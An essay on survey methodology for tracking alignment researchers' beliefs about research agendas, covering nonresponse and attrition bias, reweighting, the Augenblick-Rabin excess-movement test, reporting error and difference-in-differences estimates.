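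The dispute over the memos is the easiest to settle. If the organisers recorded when each person responded, they could compare answers from before and after the memos appeared. They can't change who was invited, but a future survey could report results by intellectual group and seniority.

The results also cover only the 59 respondents who agreed to publication. The field is small, so an attendee with an unusual combination of views might worry that colleagues would recognise her from her answers. If people with unpopular opinions refused more often, the published answers show more agreement than there was among all respondents.

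### Who joined LEAP

LEAP's organisers built a separate frame for each of their four groups of experts. For computer scientists, they used highly cited authors and the authors of top-rated conference papers. For industry, they looked for contributors to leading models and staff at well-funded AI companies. Murphy and colleagues report how many people from each frame completed at least one survey:

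| Sampled as | In the frame | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economists | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry professionals | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy professionals | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

(The panel's 76 computer scientists are a different count, based on people's current jobs and including some who joined on a colleague's recommendation.)

People in the policy frame were about three times as likely to take part as people in the industry frame. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, while people with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents. Gaps this size are a reason to check for nonresponse bias, the error that arises when the people who answer differ in their views from the people who don't.

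Murphy and colleagues corrected for the gaps by raking, which adjusts each person's weight until the sample matches the sampling frame on several characteristics at once. They used age, experience, gender, continent, education, employment at a top lab and ties to effective altruism. Weighting cut the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raised the share from top labs to 16%. The main forecasts barely changed, so uneven participation across these groups probably had little effect on them.

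An alignment survey couldn't use this list of characteristics unchanged. LEAP's definition of a tie to effective altruism includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. Almost every alignment researcher would qualify, so weighting on it would change little.

### When reweighting works

Suppose a field has 600 researchers. The 150 who work at AI companies give an agenda an average credence of 70%, and the other 450 average 30%, so the true average is 40%.

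A survey gets answers from 12 company researchers and 72 others, and each group's respondents are typical of it. Company staff are a quarter of the field but only a seventh of the sample, so the raw average is 35.7% when the field's average is 40%. The organisers correct this by giving each company researcher a weight of 1.75 (a quarter divided by a seventh) and everyone else a weight of 0.875, which brings the survey's average to 40%.

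Now suppose that whether people answer depends on what they believe. Every researcher is either a believer, who says 80%, or a sceptic, who says 20%. The companies employ 125 believers and 25 sceptics, and the rest of the field has 75 believers and 375 sceptics, so the averages are the same as before. The survey is answered by 24% of believers and 8% of sceptics, because sceptics find the questions tedious.

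| | True average | Believers who answer | Sceptics who answer | Respondents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 70% | 30 | 2 | 76.3% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 18 | 30 | 42.5% |

The raw average of these 80 answers is 56%. Weighting by employer lowers it to 51%, which is still 11 points too high because the weights correct the balance between companies and everyone else but not the shortage of sceptics within each group.

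Organisers would do better to weight responses by something more closely related to the belief, such as the agenda each person works on, which they can often find out for nonrespondents too. They could also phone 40 randomly chosen nonrespondents and ask each a single question. *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* (Wagner, Leissou and colleagues) describes a large American health study whose organisers sent interviewers to people who had ignored the online survey. This significantly reduced the bias but was expensive, and 40 phone calls would cost much less.

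If the bias were 11 points in every wave, the measured change would still be right. But when researchers' chance of answering depends on their credence, the bias will usually change as credences do.

### When losing faith means leaving the panel

Attrition, the loss of panel members between waves, is a particular problem in a survey about agendas because a change in belief may lead someone to drop out. A researcher who loses faith in interpretability may move to another agenda and find the questions less interesting, or leave AI safety and lose the work address the organisers use to contact her. She may also stay in interpretability but stop answering because she doesn't want to put her doubts on record.

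Suppose 100 researchers all give an agenda a 50% chance of working. A year later, half still say 50% and half say 20%, so the true average has dropped to 35%. If 40 of those who stayed at 50% answer the second survey but only 20 of those who fell to 20% do, the average among the 60 respondents is 40%. The survey shows a fall of 10 points instead of 15, and a third of respondents changed their minds, compared with half of the original group. Comparing each person only with their own earlier answer doesn't correct this, because the people who dropped out have no second answer to compare.

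Evidence from political surveys suggests that people drop out more from lack of interest than from disappointment. Wagner and colleagues cite a study of an American election survey in which the people who dropped out were less interested in politics than those who stayed. They also cite a review of German election panels, which found that voters on the winning and losing sides were equally likely to answer the next wave. The comparison with alignment researchers is limited, because a researcher who gives up on an agenda often has to find other work, while a voter whose party loses can keep following politics.

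The bias could also run toward pessimism. A researcher who decides that an agenda's main problem is nearly solved might move on, and those who remain would seem more pessimistic than the original group.

### Putting limits on the damage

Organisers can't know what the missing people would have said, but they can bound the full panel's average because a credence has to lie between 0 and 100%. Suppose 100 people averaged 50% in the first wave, and 80 of them return and average 45%. If the other 20 would all have said 0%, the full panel's average is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 0, or 36%. If they would all have said 100%, it is 56%. The change for the whole panel was therefore between a fall of 14 points and a rise of 6.

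If a share r of the panel returns with an average credence of m per cent, the full panel's average lies between rm and rm + 100(1 − r). The width of that range in percentage points equals the percentage of people missing, so losing 20% of the panel leaves a range of 20 points, which may still be useful. The same method is hopeless for people who never joined. With about 90% of invitees missing, as in *Expert Survey*, the range for a credence question would be about 90 points.

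Extra assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose the missing 20 also averaged 50% at first, and the organisers assume that this average moved by no more than 20 points. Their average is then between 30% and 70%, so the full panel's average is between 42% and 50%, and confidence either fell or stayed the same.

It can be more useful to calculate what the missing people would have had to answer for the panel's average not to have fallen at all. They would need to average 70%, which is 20 points higher than before. Readers can then judge whether people who stopped answering a survey about an agenda had become that much more hopeful about it. These limits do not account for chance differences between the panel and the field.

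### Keeping people in the panel

The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second waves but by only 4% between the second and third. Wagner and colleagues mention another panel in which unusually many people refused to take part in the second wave. An alignment panel could therefore treat its first wave as practice and use the second as its baseline, after the least committed people have dropped out. Those people may have had different views, so the organisers should keep their first answers and compare them with the first answers of those who stayed.

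In an experiment reported in *Intervals, Incentives, and Individual Habits*, the gap between sessions affected dropout more than pay did. The experiment recruited 1,798 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, and asked them to complete five sessions. 80% completed all five when the sessions were a week apart, compared with 50% when they were four weeks apart. Paying £9 an hour instead of £6, or adding a bonus for finishing, had no significant effect. Some surveys of experts pay participants or are considering it. LEAP's fee works out at about $227 an hour for an expert who takes the median time. *Expert Survey* fell short of its target for responses, and its organisers say they may offer an honorarium next time.

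An alignment panel would probably have gaps of months between surveys. It still might not lose more people than a Prolific panel, because alignment researchers care about the subject and many Prolific users are just looking for the next paid task. Weekly surveys might not work, because there would be almost no new results to ask about. Wagner and colleagues report mixed findings on how often to survey people. In one study, people kept responding at a higher rate when they got short surveys every two weeks than when they got full-length ones every four. In an older comparison, panels with more waves or more frequent interviews lost more people.

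The evidence on length is mixed too, but people who find a survey burdensome are clearly more likely to skip the next one. In data that Wagner and colleagues present, 72% of people who felt no burden after the first wave answered the second, compared with 52% of those who felt somewhat or very burdened. The gap was nearly as large in the fourth wave. If the burden comes from explaining every answer in writing, organisers could ask for reasons only when a credence has moved by more than, say, 10 points. Some panelists would then learn to report smaller changes, so it would be safer to also ask for the reasons behind one randomly chosen answer.

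Extra money may be most useful for bringing back people who have missed a wave. One study in the same review found that larger payments raised participation only in that group. Another found no sign that paying reluctant people more made them hold out for extra money the next time.

### After a change of job

Researchers change jobs often, and some employers disappear, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did in 2024. Organisers who hold only a work address will lose many of these people. They should ask at the start for a personal address and the name of someone who would know where to find the panelist. In an American study of older people, the 2018 response rate was 18.5 percentage points higher among members who had named such a contact. Wagner and colleagues warn that this may only mean cooperative people are more willing to name someone.

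Surveying researchers before and after they change jobs can show whether their beliefs or their jobs changed first. Suppose a researcher on an interpretability team gives interpretability a 60% chance of working. She says 55% just after joining an evaluations team, and 25% a year later. She seems to have moved for some other reason and lost confidence afterwards, perhaps because of her new colleagues or new results. Organisers who keep surveying people after they leave can still publish a separate average for those who currently work in the field.

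Former employees may also be freer to answer. Companies often forbid staff to reveal unpublished results, and a researcher's probability estimates can reveal them. If a researcher at an AI company lowers her estimate that interpretability tools will pass a test from 60% to 10%, anyone who can identify her may guess that her team ran the test and the tools failed. To avoid this, she might leave the question blank or quit the panel. This may be one reason so few lab staff joined LEAP, though they are also busy and well paid. Leaving a company doesn't always end the restrictions. In 2024, OpenAI released former staff from agreements that had barred them from criticising it.

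Organisers could ask employers in advance whether staff may give credences about public milestones, and promise never to publish an average for a small group. They could also offer "I'm not free to answer" as an option separate from "I don't know". When they calculate the limits on an average, they should treat people who choose it as missing, because they may be the ones who know the most. If several researchers at one company switched to that option in the same month, it would suggest that something had happened there, so the organisers would have to think carefully before publishing even the number of people who chose it.

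## How much belief change new evidence can justify

If a researcher's credence in an agenda swings by 20 or 30 points every few months and keeps returning to the middle, something is probably wrong, even if nobody knows what her credence should have been. Evidence strong enough to move her that far should, on average, also make her more certain about whether the agenda will work. Organisers who survey the same people several times can check whether they became more certain.

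The standard of comparison is a Bayesian, an idealised person who revises her credences exactly as the rules of probability require. Nobody always does this, but the ideal sets a limit on how much credences should change.

### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to lose confidence

Suppose a researcher has a 40% credence that interpretability tools will catch most deceptive models over the next decade. A team is about to publish a test of the tools, and she thinks they have an 80% chance of passing if the proposition is true and 30% if it is false. The overall chance of a pass is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 50%. Her credence would rise to 0.32/0.50, or 64%, after a pass and fall to 0.08/0.50, or 16%, after a failure. Because the two results are equally likely, her expected credence after the test is the average of 64% and 16%, which is 40%, the same as her credence now.

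The same is true of any other numbers. If she expected her credence to average 30% after the test, she would already have a reason to lower it to 30%. Probability theorists call a sequence with this property a martingale, meaning that the best forecast of its next value is its present value.

The rule concerns the average of her possible future credences, which can differ from the most likely one. In the earlier example of an event with a 20% chance each year, the researcher could be 80% sure that her credence would drop from 74% to 67% in the first year, with a 20% chance that the event would happen and her credence would rise to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 74%. A researcher whose credence falls a few points every year while she waits for a breakthrough may therefore be reasoning correctly.

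### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns the martingale rule into a test. The results below come from a full 2019 draft of the paper.

Let p be a person's credence in one wave and q her credence in the next. The test uses two quantities:

- belief movement: (q − p)²
- uncertainty reduction: p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

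If a researcher's credence is p, then p(1 − p) measures how unsure she is. It is 0.25 at a credence of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. Unlike movement, uncertainty reduction can be negative, which happens when she becomes less sure.

Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives the excess movement:

(q − p)² − p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = 2p² − 2pq − p + q = (2p − 1)(p − q)

When she gives her first answer, p is fixed and only q is unknown. For a Bayesian, the expected value of q is p, so the expected values of (p − q) and of the excess are both zero. The same holds when we add up any number of waves, so a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals her expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence she receives.

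In the example, her credence moves 24 points whether the tools pass or fail, so the movement is 0.24², or 0.0576. Her uncertainty starts at 0.24 and would fall to 0.2304 after a pass or 0.1344 after a failure, for an average of 0.1824. The expected reduction is therefore also 0.0576.

The movement test uses only people's answers, so organisers can do this calculation without knowing whether interpretability catches deceptive models. A Brier score requires a known outcome, but organisers can use the movement test even on questions about agendas that may never be settled.

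It also limits how much each person should expect her beliefs to move. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so a Bayesian who currently assigns probability p should expect total movement of at most p(1 − p) over the rest of her life. At 50%, that is 0.25. A 15-point change adds 0.15², or 0.0225, so she should expect at most about eleven such changes. Someone who changed by 15 points every quarter would reach eleven in less than three years. Some people will exceed the limit because of an unusual run of evidence, but a whole panel shouldn't do so on question after question.

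A Bayesian can expect her credence to move only so much, because credences are bounded at 0 and 100%. Dates have no such bounds, so a forecaster who moves her expected date for AGI from 2027 to 2030 and back might be a perfect Bayesian. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values can be very likely under some pattern of evidence. To test whether her revisions were Bayesian, organisers would also need to know how uncertain she was about the date.

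### One researcher's answers

Suppose a researcher says 50%, 70%, 40% and 60% in four successive waves.

| Change | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 70% to 40% | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

A Bayesian can easily produce a path like hers, even though she moved seventeen times as much as her uncertainty fell, because movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average. Suppose a Bayesian starts at 50% and receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way three times in four. Three times in eight, the evidence conflicts, and she goes to 75% or 25% and then back to 50%, with movement of 0.125 and no reduction in uncertainty. Otherwise she ends at 10% or 90%, and her uncertainty falls by more than she moved. Movement and uncertainty reduction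 both average 0.10.

One person's series of beliefs can show irrationality only if it moves an extreme amount. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement (the sum of squared changes in belief) above about 2.07. Reaching that total would take more than fifty changes of 20 percentage points.

A single path of beliefs cannot show that someone moved too little. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. An observer starts out 50% confident that he will win and grows slightly more confident each day he doesn't make one. If she reaches 100% in ten steps, her total movement is only about 0.026, while her uncertainty falls by 0.25. She reasoned correctly, since a gaffe would have sharply lowered her confidence, but none happened. A researcher whose confidence in a favoured method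 rises a few points each quarter because nobody has yet shown that it fails could also be reasoning correctly.

The first row of the table shows that any change from 50% has zero excess, because 2p − 1 is zero at 50%. If every panelist went from 50% to 75% on every question, they would be breaking the martingale rule, but the test wouldn't detect it.

### Why a hundred people are not a hundred tests

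To test a panel, organisers average the excess over many changes and check whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin recommend doing this only if total movement is at least 3. They based this threshold on simulations and admit it is somewhat arbitrary. If a typical change is 10 percentage points, which is movement of 0.01, organisers need 300 changes to reach it. A researcher who gives credences for 20 propositions every quarter would take nearly four years to supply them.

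Eighty researchers with the same questionnaire would supply 1,600 changes in one quarter, but many of those changes would be reactions to the same news. Suppose 100 researchers all have a credence of 70% in an agenda, and a result is due that is equally likely to take them all to 90% or to 50%. If the result is bad, each person's movement is 0.04 and their uncertainty rises by 0.04, so each has an excess of 0.08. A hundred identical readings would look like overwhelming evidence of overreaction, but they all depend on the same chance outcome and so amount to one observation. If the result is good, all hundred will have an excess of −0.08, which would look like equally strong evidence of underreaction.

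Real panelists would not react identically, but partly similar reactions reduce the effective sample size nearly as much. If the correlation between people's excess movement on one proposition is r, then n people provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two people.

Adding propositions improves the test much more than adding people, provided different events drive beliefs about them. Twenty propositions about AI whose answers all depend on the same model releases may be only as informative as a handful of independent ones. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who treated each piece of evidence as a fifth stronger than it was, with up to 100 pieces of evidence in each sequence of beliefs. The test detected the error 23% of the time with 30 independent sequences and 62% of the time with 100. An alignment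 panel would have few independent sequences in its first few years, so it would detect only severe overreaction.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on data from a forecasting project in which volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and could revise them whenever they liked. The project paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. The data cover 593,218 assessments by 3,408 people, but only 291 events. The standard errors allow for correlation among answers from the same person or about the same event.

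The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and the excess was about four standard errors from zero. The 20% includes a final step to 0% or 100% when each event was settled. Without that step, the excess was 32%. This is the better comparison for questions about research agendas, because most of those questions will have no such step.

Excess movement also seems to be a personal trait. Among people who made an above-average number of assessments, those with high excess in the first half of a year tended to have high excess in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71. The correlation for all forecasters was only 0.23, probably because many gave too few answers to measure their excess reliably. An alignment panel could check for this trait, because if a researcher's beliefs swing on every topic, a swing in her beliefs about interpretability is weak evidence about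 that agenda.

Two other data sets came much closer to equality. The baseball site FanGraphs estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, and its estimates moved 7% less than they should have. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once Augenblick and Rabin dropped very small trades. Caprini (2022), in *Analysis of Excess Movement in nflfastR's Win Probability Prediction Streams*, tested one model of American football and one of baseball, and found that neither moved significantly too much or too little. He thought both had outperformed FanGraphs, but he had about a twentieth as many observations for each, so he could have missed a small error.

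The near-equality on Betfair may result from two opposite errors offsetting each other. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that betting prices moved too much early in a game and too little near its end. In the paper's experiment, with 16 strengths of evidence, people overreacted to evidence that was right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to evidence that was right at least two-thirds of the time. They treated the weakest evidence as twice as strong as it was.

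In most months, alignment researchers see only weak evidence about questions that are far from settled, so some excess movement is likely even if every panelist answers sincerely and nobody copies anyone. Researchers might also change their beliefs too much after a stream of minor posts and too little after a decisive experiment, and these errors could cancel out in the average. Organisers should therefore report quiet and eventful waves separately.

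### Careless answers look like overreaction

Suppose a researcher's credence stays at 60% all year, but she says 55% in one wave and 65% in the next because she doesn't think hard about the difference. The survey would show a 10-point increase even though her credence didn't change.

Each reported answer can be modelled as the true credence plus a random error that averages zero, has variance s² and is independent of the errors in other waves. The difference between two reports contains two errors, so expected movement rises by 2s² at each step. The errors also make people look slightly more certain than they are, because they lower the expected value of p(1 − p) by s². This reduction is the same in both waves, so it cancels when organisers subtract one value from the other. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to the beliefs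 of language models, makes the same point. Errors therefore add 2s² of excess movement per step.

A reporting error of 5 points adds 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, to measured movement, and an error of 10 points adds 0.02. If researchers' real credences change by about 10 points between waves, real movement is 0.01, and a 10-point reporting error would raise measured movement to 0.03, three times the real amount.

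Augenblick and Rabin calculated that error would need a standard deviation of about 8 points on average, and about 13 points for credences near 50%, to explain their forecasters' whole excess of 0.0137 per step. They call this implausibly high, but that much error seems less implausible for a vague question about an agenda that a respondent last thought about three months ago.

*How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that people's expectations in a nationally representative survey about wages moved more than five times as much as their uncertainty fell. Simulations suggested that reporting error alone was unlikely to explain this. But the ratio becomes huge when people learn little, because it divides by the fall in uncertainty, which is then close to zero. In a survey about agendas, uncertainty may hardly fall for years, so the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction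 is safer to report than their ratio.

A panel can have a lot of excess movement even when its published averages look normal. Its average uncertainty equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of its members' credences, where m is the average credence. Suppose the average is 50% and the standard deviation is 25 points in both waves, and the correlation between people's two answers is 0.7, as in the earlier calculation of a panel's precision. Average uncertainty is then 0.1875 in both waves. Since it has not fallen, the average squared change of 2 × 0.25² × 0.3, or 0.0375, is all excess. Five changes of that size would add up to all the movement that the panel's initial uncertainty can justify. On a single proposition, the excess might be due to chance in what evidence arrived, but if it appeared on most propositions, noisy answers would be a likely reason. A reporting error of about 14 points would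 account for all of it.

### Asking again after two weeks

Organisers can estimate the error by repeating a question before there has been time for much news. Suppose five researchers answer and then answer again a fortnight later:

| | First answer | Second answer | Difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 35 | −5 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
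| D | 20 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| E | 80 | 70 | −10 | 100 |

The squared differences average 50. If no credence really changed, this average estimates 2s², so s² is 25 and the typical error is 5 points. A real estimate would need far more than five people. On a 0-to-1 scale, 2s² is 0.005, which is the amount to subtract from the movement at each step. If the average squared change between quarterly waves is 0.020, the correction leaves about 0.015.

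Repeating the questions after two weeks is a compromise. People asked again after two days may remember their answers and repeat them, which makes the measurement error look too small. If the gap is two months, some of them will have real reasons to answer differently, and the error will look too large. A mood that lasts a month is harder to deal with, because it affects both answers but has gone by the next quarterly survey, so its passing can look like a change in belief. Organisers could repeat the questions with a random third of the panel, hide them among new ones, and discard the repeat answers if an important research result appears in between.

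The variation may not always be an error in reporting. Wolff and Bauer (2018), in *Elusive Beliefs*, suggest that people are often unsure of their own probabilities. In their model, a person has a range of possible beliefs that she can't inspect directly, and she draws one from it whenever she needs a belief. A researcher who says 55% one week and 65% the next may have reported each draw accurately. Augenblick and Rabin make the related point that large random swings in a person's real beliefs are a failure of rationality and perhaps ought to count against her. In an alignment survey, random swings are still worth separating from responses to news, because a funder would not want to act on either draw as if it were a discovery.

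Little has been published on how closely experts reproduce their own probabilities when asked again. Wallsten and Budescu (1983) reviewed studies of how people put numbers on their uncertainty, and treated experts and non-experts separately. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* compares numerical probabilities, odds and pie diagrams, and reports that no earlier study had examined their reliability comprehensively. No test-retest figure for alignment researchers appears to exist. A figure from doctors would be a doubtful substitute, because doctors see many similar cases and learn how they turned out.

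If the geopolitical forecasters did not underreact to news, reporting error caused at most all of their excess belief change, so its standard deviation was at most about 8 points. In a panel whose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 8-point error would give a correlation of about 0.9 between an answer and its immediate repeat. Alignment researchers' reporting error could easily be larger, since most questions about agendas are much less clear than "will this country hold an election by June?"

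### Enthusiasts who cool and people who say 50%

Reporting error also makes enthusiasts seem to lose confidence between waves, even if their beliefs haven't changed. The people who give the highest answers in one wave include some whose true credence is high and some whose error happened to be positive. Those errors won't repeat, so the group's average will usually be lower in the next wave, an effect called regression to the mean.

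Suppose researchers' true credences that interpretability will work don't change between waves, and average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If reporting error has a standard deviation of 10 points, true differences make up 400/(400 + 100), or 80%, of the variance in the answers. People who say 80% are 30 points above the average, so their expected answer in the next wave is 50 + 0.8 × 30, or 74%. Those who say 20% will move up to 26% on average. The organisers could accurately report that the strongest supporters' answers had fallen six points and the critics' had risen, but reporting error would account for both shifts.

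The easiest remedy is to use one set of answers to choose the groups and other answers to measure the change. If organisers survey people twice in January, they can identify the enthusiasts from the first survey, then measure how the enthusiasts' answers change between the second survey and April.

Rounding is usually less serious. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% left measured movement almost unchanged, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it by about 9%. In other simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% raised or lowered measured movement depending on the strength of the evidence, so there is no standard correction.

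Answering 50% to mean "I haven't kept up" does more harm. If a researcher says 80%, then 50% in a busy quarter, then 80% again, her movement (the sum of her squared changes) is 0.18, but her uncertainty hasn't fallen. With an "I don't know" option, her record would show a gap instead of two apparent 30-point changes of mind.

### Herds that pass and honest researchers who fail

Even with clean data, the test shows only whether people changed their beliefs too much or too little, not why. People can change them too much by forgetting old evidence or by exaggerating new evidence, for example because a famous colleague is excited about it.

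Researchers who copy someone else's beliefs can easily pass this test. Suppose one researcher reads every paper and updates perfectly, and 79 others copy her credences within the same survey wave. All 80 have identical credences, so each has an expected excess of zero, even though 79 of them looked at no evidence.

If other researchers slowly copy a colleague's change in belief, they tend to look too cautious. Suppose she goes from 50% to 80% in one wave, so her movement and uncertainty reduction are both 0.09. Her followers go to 65% in that wave and 80% in the next. Their uncertainty also falls by 0.09, but their movement is only 2 × 0.15², or 0.045. Survey organisers who expected herding to appear as large swings would miss this group.

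The test also passes people who ignore evidence, because they behave the same way as a Bayesian who never saw it. It doesn't detect wrong starting credences either. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who started with the wrong credence but updated correctly, the test flagged them about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it mistakenly flags perfect Bayesians.

Honest researchers can fail this test if a proposition changes meaning between waves. For example, if the field starts to use "deceptive" for a wider range of behaviour, careful people will change their answers without having learned anything about the original claim. Researchers can also fail because of an unusual year. Suppose they reasonably give 80% to each of ten propositions about different agendas, and then several methods fail at once on a new kind of model. If they drop to 60% on all ten, the excess is 0.12 for each,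 and the panel seems to have overreacted ten times, but they may have judged the evidence correctly and been unlucky once. In that case, a test that treated the ten propositions as independent would give high confidence in the wrong conclusion, and no one could detect the mistake from the credences alone.

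## Linking changes of belief to particular results

The movement test can't show what changed researchers' minds, so organisers who want to link a change to a particular result have to start before that result is published. They name a forthcoming result, then ask each researcher for her credence in the agenda and how likely the result would be if the agenda works and if it doesn't. After publication they ask for her credence again and compare it with the one her earlier answers implied.

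### Saying in advance what a result would mean

Suppose the same researcher, who has a 40% credence that interpretability tools will catch most deceptive models, now thinks the tools have a 30% chance of failing the coming test if that proposition is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 30% divided by 60%, or 0.5.

To apply the ratio, organisers convert her credence into odds, which are the probability that the proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false:

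new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Her odds start at 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. A failure halves them to 0.33, which is a credence of 25%. A pass multiplies her starting odds by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, so her credence should rise to 54% if the tools pass.

The tools fail, and in the next wave she lowers her estimate from 40% to 33%. Her earlier answers implied a drop to 25%, so she has under-reacted by her own standard. Her odds fell to 0.49, about three-quarters of their previous value, so she treated the failure as much weaker evidence than she had said it would be.

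The organisers can make this comparison without deciding how good the test was. A colleague who expected the test to prove almost nothing might have given a ratio of 0.95, and she can stay at 40% without being inconsistent.

One person's shortfall is weak evidence, so organisers need to average over many people. If both of a person's credences have a reporting error of 5 points, the gap between the reported and implied credences has a typical error of about 6 points, not counting any error in the ratio.

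A shortfall can also have an innocent explanation, such as good news about interpretability in the same quarter or a test that was worse than its advance description. Organisers should therefore ask for the two probabilities again after publication. If she now gives the tools a 45% chance of failing when the proposition is true, and still 60% when it is false, the ratio is 0.75, which is consistent with her 33%. Her opinion of the test has changed, perhaps because she read the methods or disliked the result.

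It also helps to ask her in advance what probability she expects to give after each outcome. If she gives a ratio of 0.5 but predicts that a failure would lower her estimate to 33%, her mistake is in combining the numbers. If she predicts 25% but gives 33% after the failure, reluctance to accept bad news becomes a more plausible explanation.

Upcoming results in alignment research are hard to name because teams rarely announce experiments months ahead and may not want rivals to know about them. Organisers could instead describe a type of result, such as the findings of the next test of interpretability tools by a team that didn't build them. They could also ask teams to disclose forthcoming work in confidence.

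### How psychologists reacted to replications

Linking changes of belief to particular results has been easier in psychology, because large groups of laboratories announce which famous experiments they will repeat. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) used 35 social-psychology studies whose replications were not yet public.

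Each participant read summaries of three original studies and gave the probability that each effect was larger than a trivial size. McDiarmid then showed some participants, chosen at random, the plans for the replications and asked what they would believe after each of six possible results. The others made no predictions, which let him test whether predicting changes how people update. Twelve to eighteen months later, both groups read the actual results and answered again, without a reminder of their earlier estimates. Of the 1,820 people who completed the first phase, 482 did not return for the second, and after other exclusions 1,096 remained in the analysis.

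McDiarmid also calculated what a Bayesian who fully trusted the replication would believe. In his example, a participant's best guess for the effect is 0.25 standard deviations, and she gives an 85% chance that it exceeds the trivial size of 0.1. A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a 27% chance that the effect exceeds 0.1.

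| Average probability that the effect was real | Evidence against the belief | Evidence for the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the replication | 63% | 68% |
| Participants' prediction for the actual result | 31% | 70% |
| After the replication | 28% | 80% |
| Bayesian calculation | 5% | 97% |

Participants changed their estimates in the right direction but not far enough. They lowered them by about three-fifths as much as the calculation required and raised them by about two-fifths as much. They still moved further than they had predicted they would, slightly so after bad news and by about ten points after good news.

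The two standards disagree partly because the calculation assumes complete trust in the replications. A psychologist who suspects that a replication differed from the original in some important way has good reason to change their belief less. But distrust doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Even when participants gave a replication the best possible marks for quality and similarity, their belief ended at 17% where the calculation gave 4%, and at 83% where it gave 98%.

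An alignment panel would have to rely mostly on the personal standard, because an agenda has no effect size to put into McDiarmid's calculation. That standard can't detect someone who always underrates evidence, because she will do so both when she predicts her reaction and when she reacts, and will therefore seem consistent.

McDiarmid found little sign that people protected their favourite beliefs. Participants did not clearly rate a replication's quality lower when its result was unwelcome. Those who most wanted an effect to be real lowered their credence more than others, mainly because they had started higher. Compared with people who had the same starting credence, they lowered it slightly less. This is encouraging, but most of these psychologists were probably rating other people's work, and an interpretability researcher whose job depends on the agenda has much more to lose.

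People who produce the evidence may react differently from people who read a summary of it. In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons questioned scientists who were running replications before they collected data, after they saw their own results, and after they saw every laboratory's results. These scientists adjusted their beliefs too much. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the effect fell sharply, largely regardless of the size of the effect they had measured. It would therefore be a mistake to correct alignment researchers' answers on the assumption that they under-react.

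Even people who analyse the same data can change their beliefs by different amounts. In a project on religiosity and well-being described in *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, 45% of the teams thought the hypothesis more likely after their analysis, 10% thought it less likely, and 45% gave the same answer as before. The teams answered on a four-point scale and their average before the analysis was already 3, so some of the unchanged teams may have already given the highest answer. Asking for a probability between 0 and 100% would have captured smaller changes.

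### Comparing readers with non-readers

Many important results will arrive without warning, so organisers will have no likelihood ratios for them. They can still compare people who read a result with people who didn't, using waves on both sides of it. The calculation is called difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (R₂ − R₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

R is the readers' average credence and N is the non-readers', with 1 for the wave before the result and 2 for the wave after. The non-readers' change is an estimate of what would have happened to the readers anyway. An agenda that the result doesn't concern provides another check. In this invented example, a negative paper on interpretability comes out between two waves:

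| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, readers | 50% | 38% | −12 |
| Interpretability, non-readers | 48% | 45% | −3 |
| Evaluations, readers | 40% | 39% | −1 |
| Evaluations, non-readers | 42% | 41% | −1 |

The estimated effect of reading the paper is a fall of 9 points (−12 − (−3) = −9). The same calculation for evaluations gives zero, so the readers did not become more pessimistic about every agenda.

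Nine points would be a large effect for one paper, but with an ordinary panel of 50 readers and 50 non-readers, organisers would miss it about a third of the time. The smallest detectable gap is about 11 points, the same as for grantees and other researchers. Subtracting the result for evaluations too makes the estimate noisier unless people's changes on the two agendas are fairly closely related. If the changes are unrelated, the smallest detectable gap grows to about 15 points.

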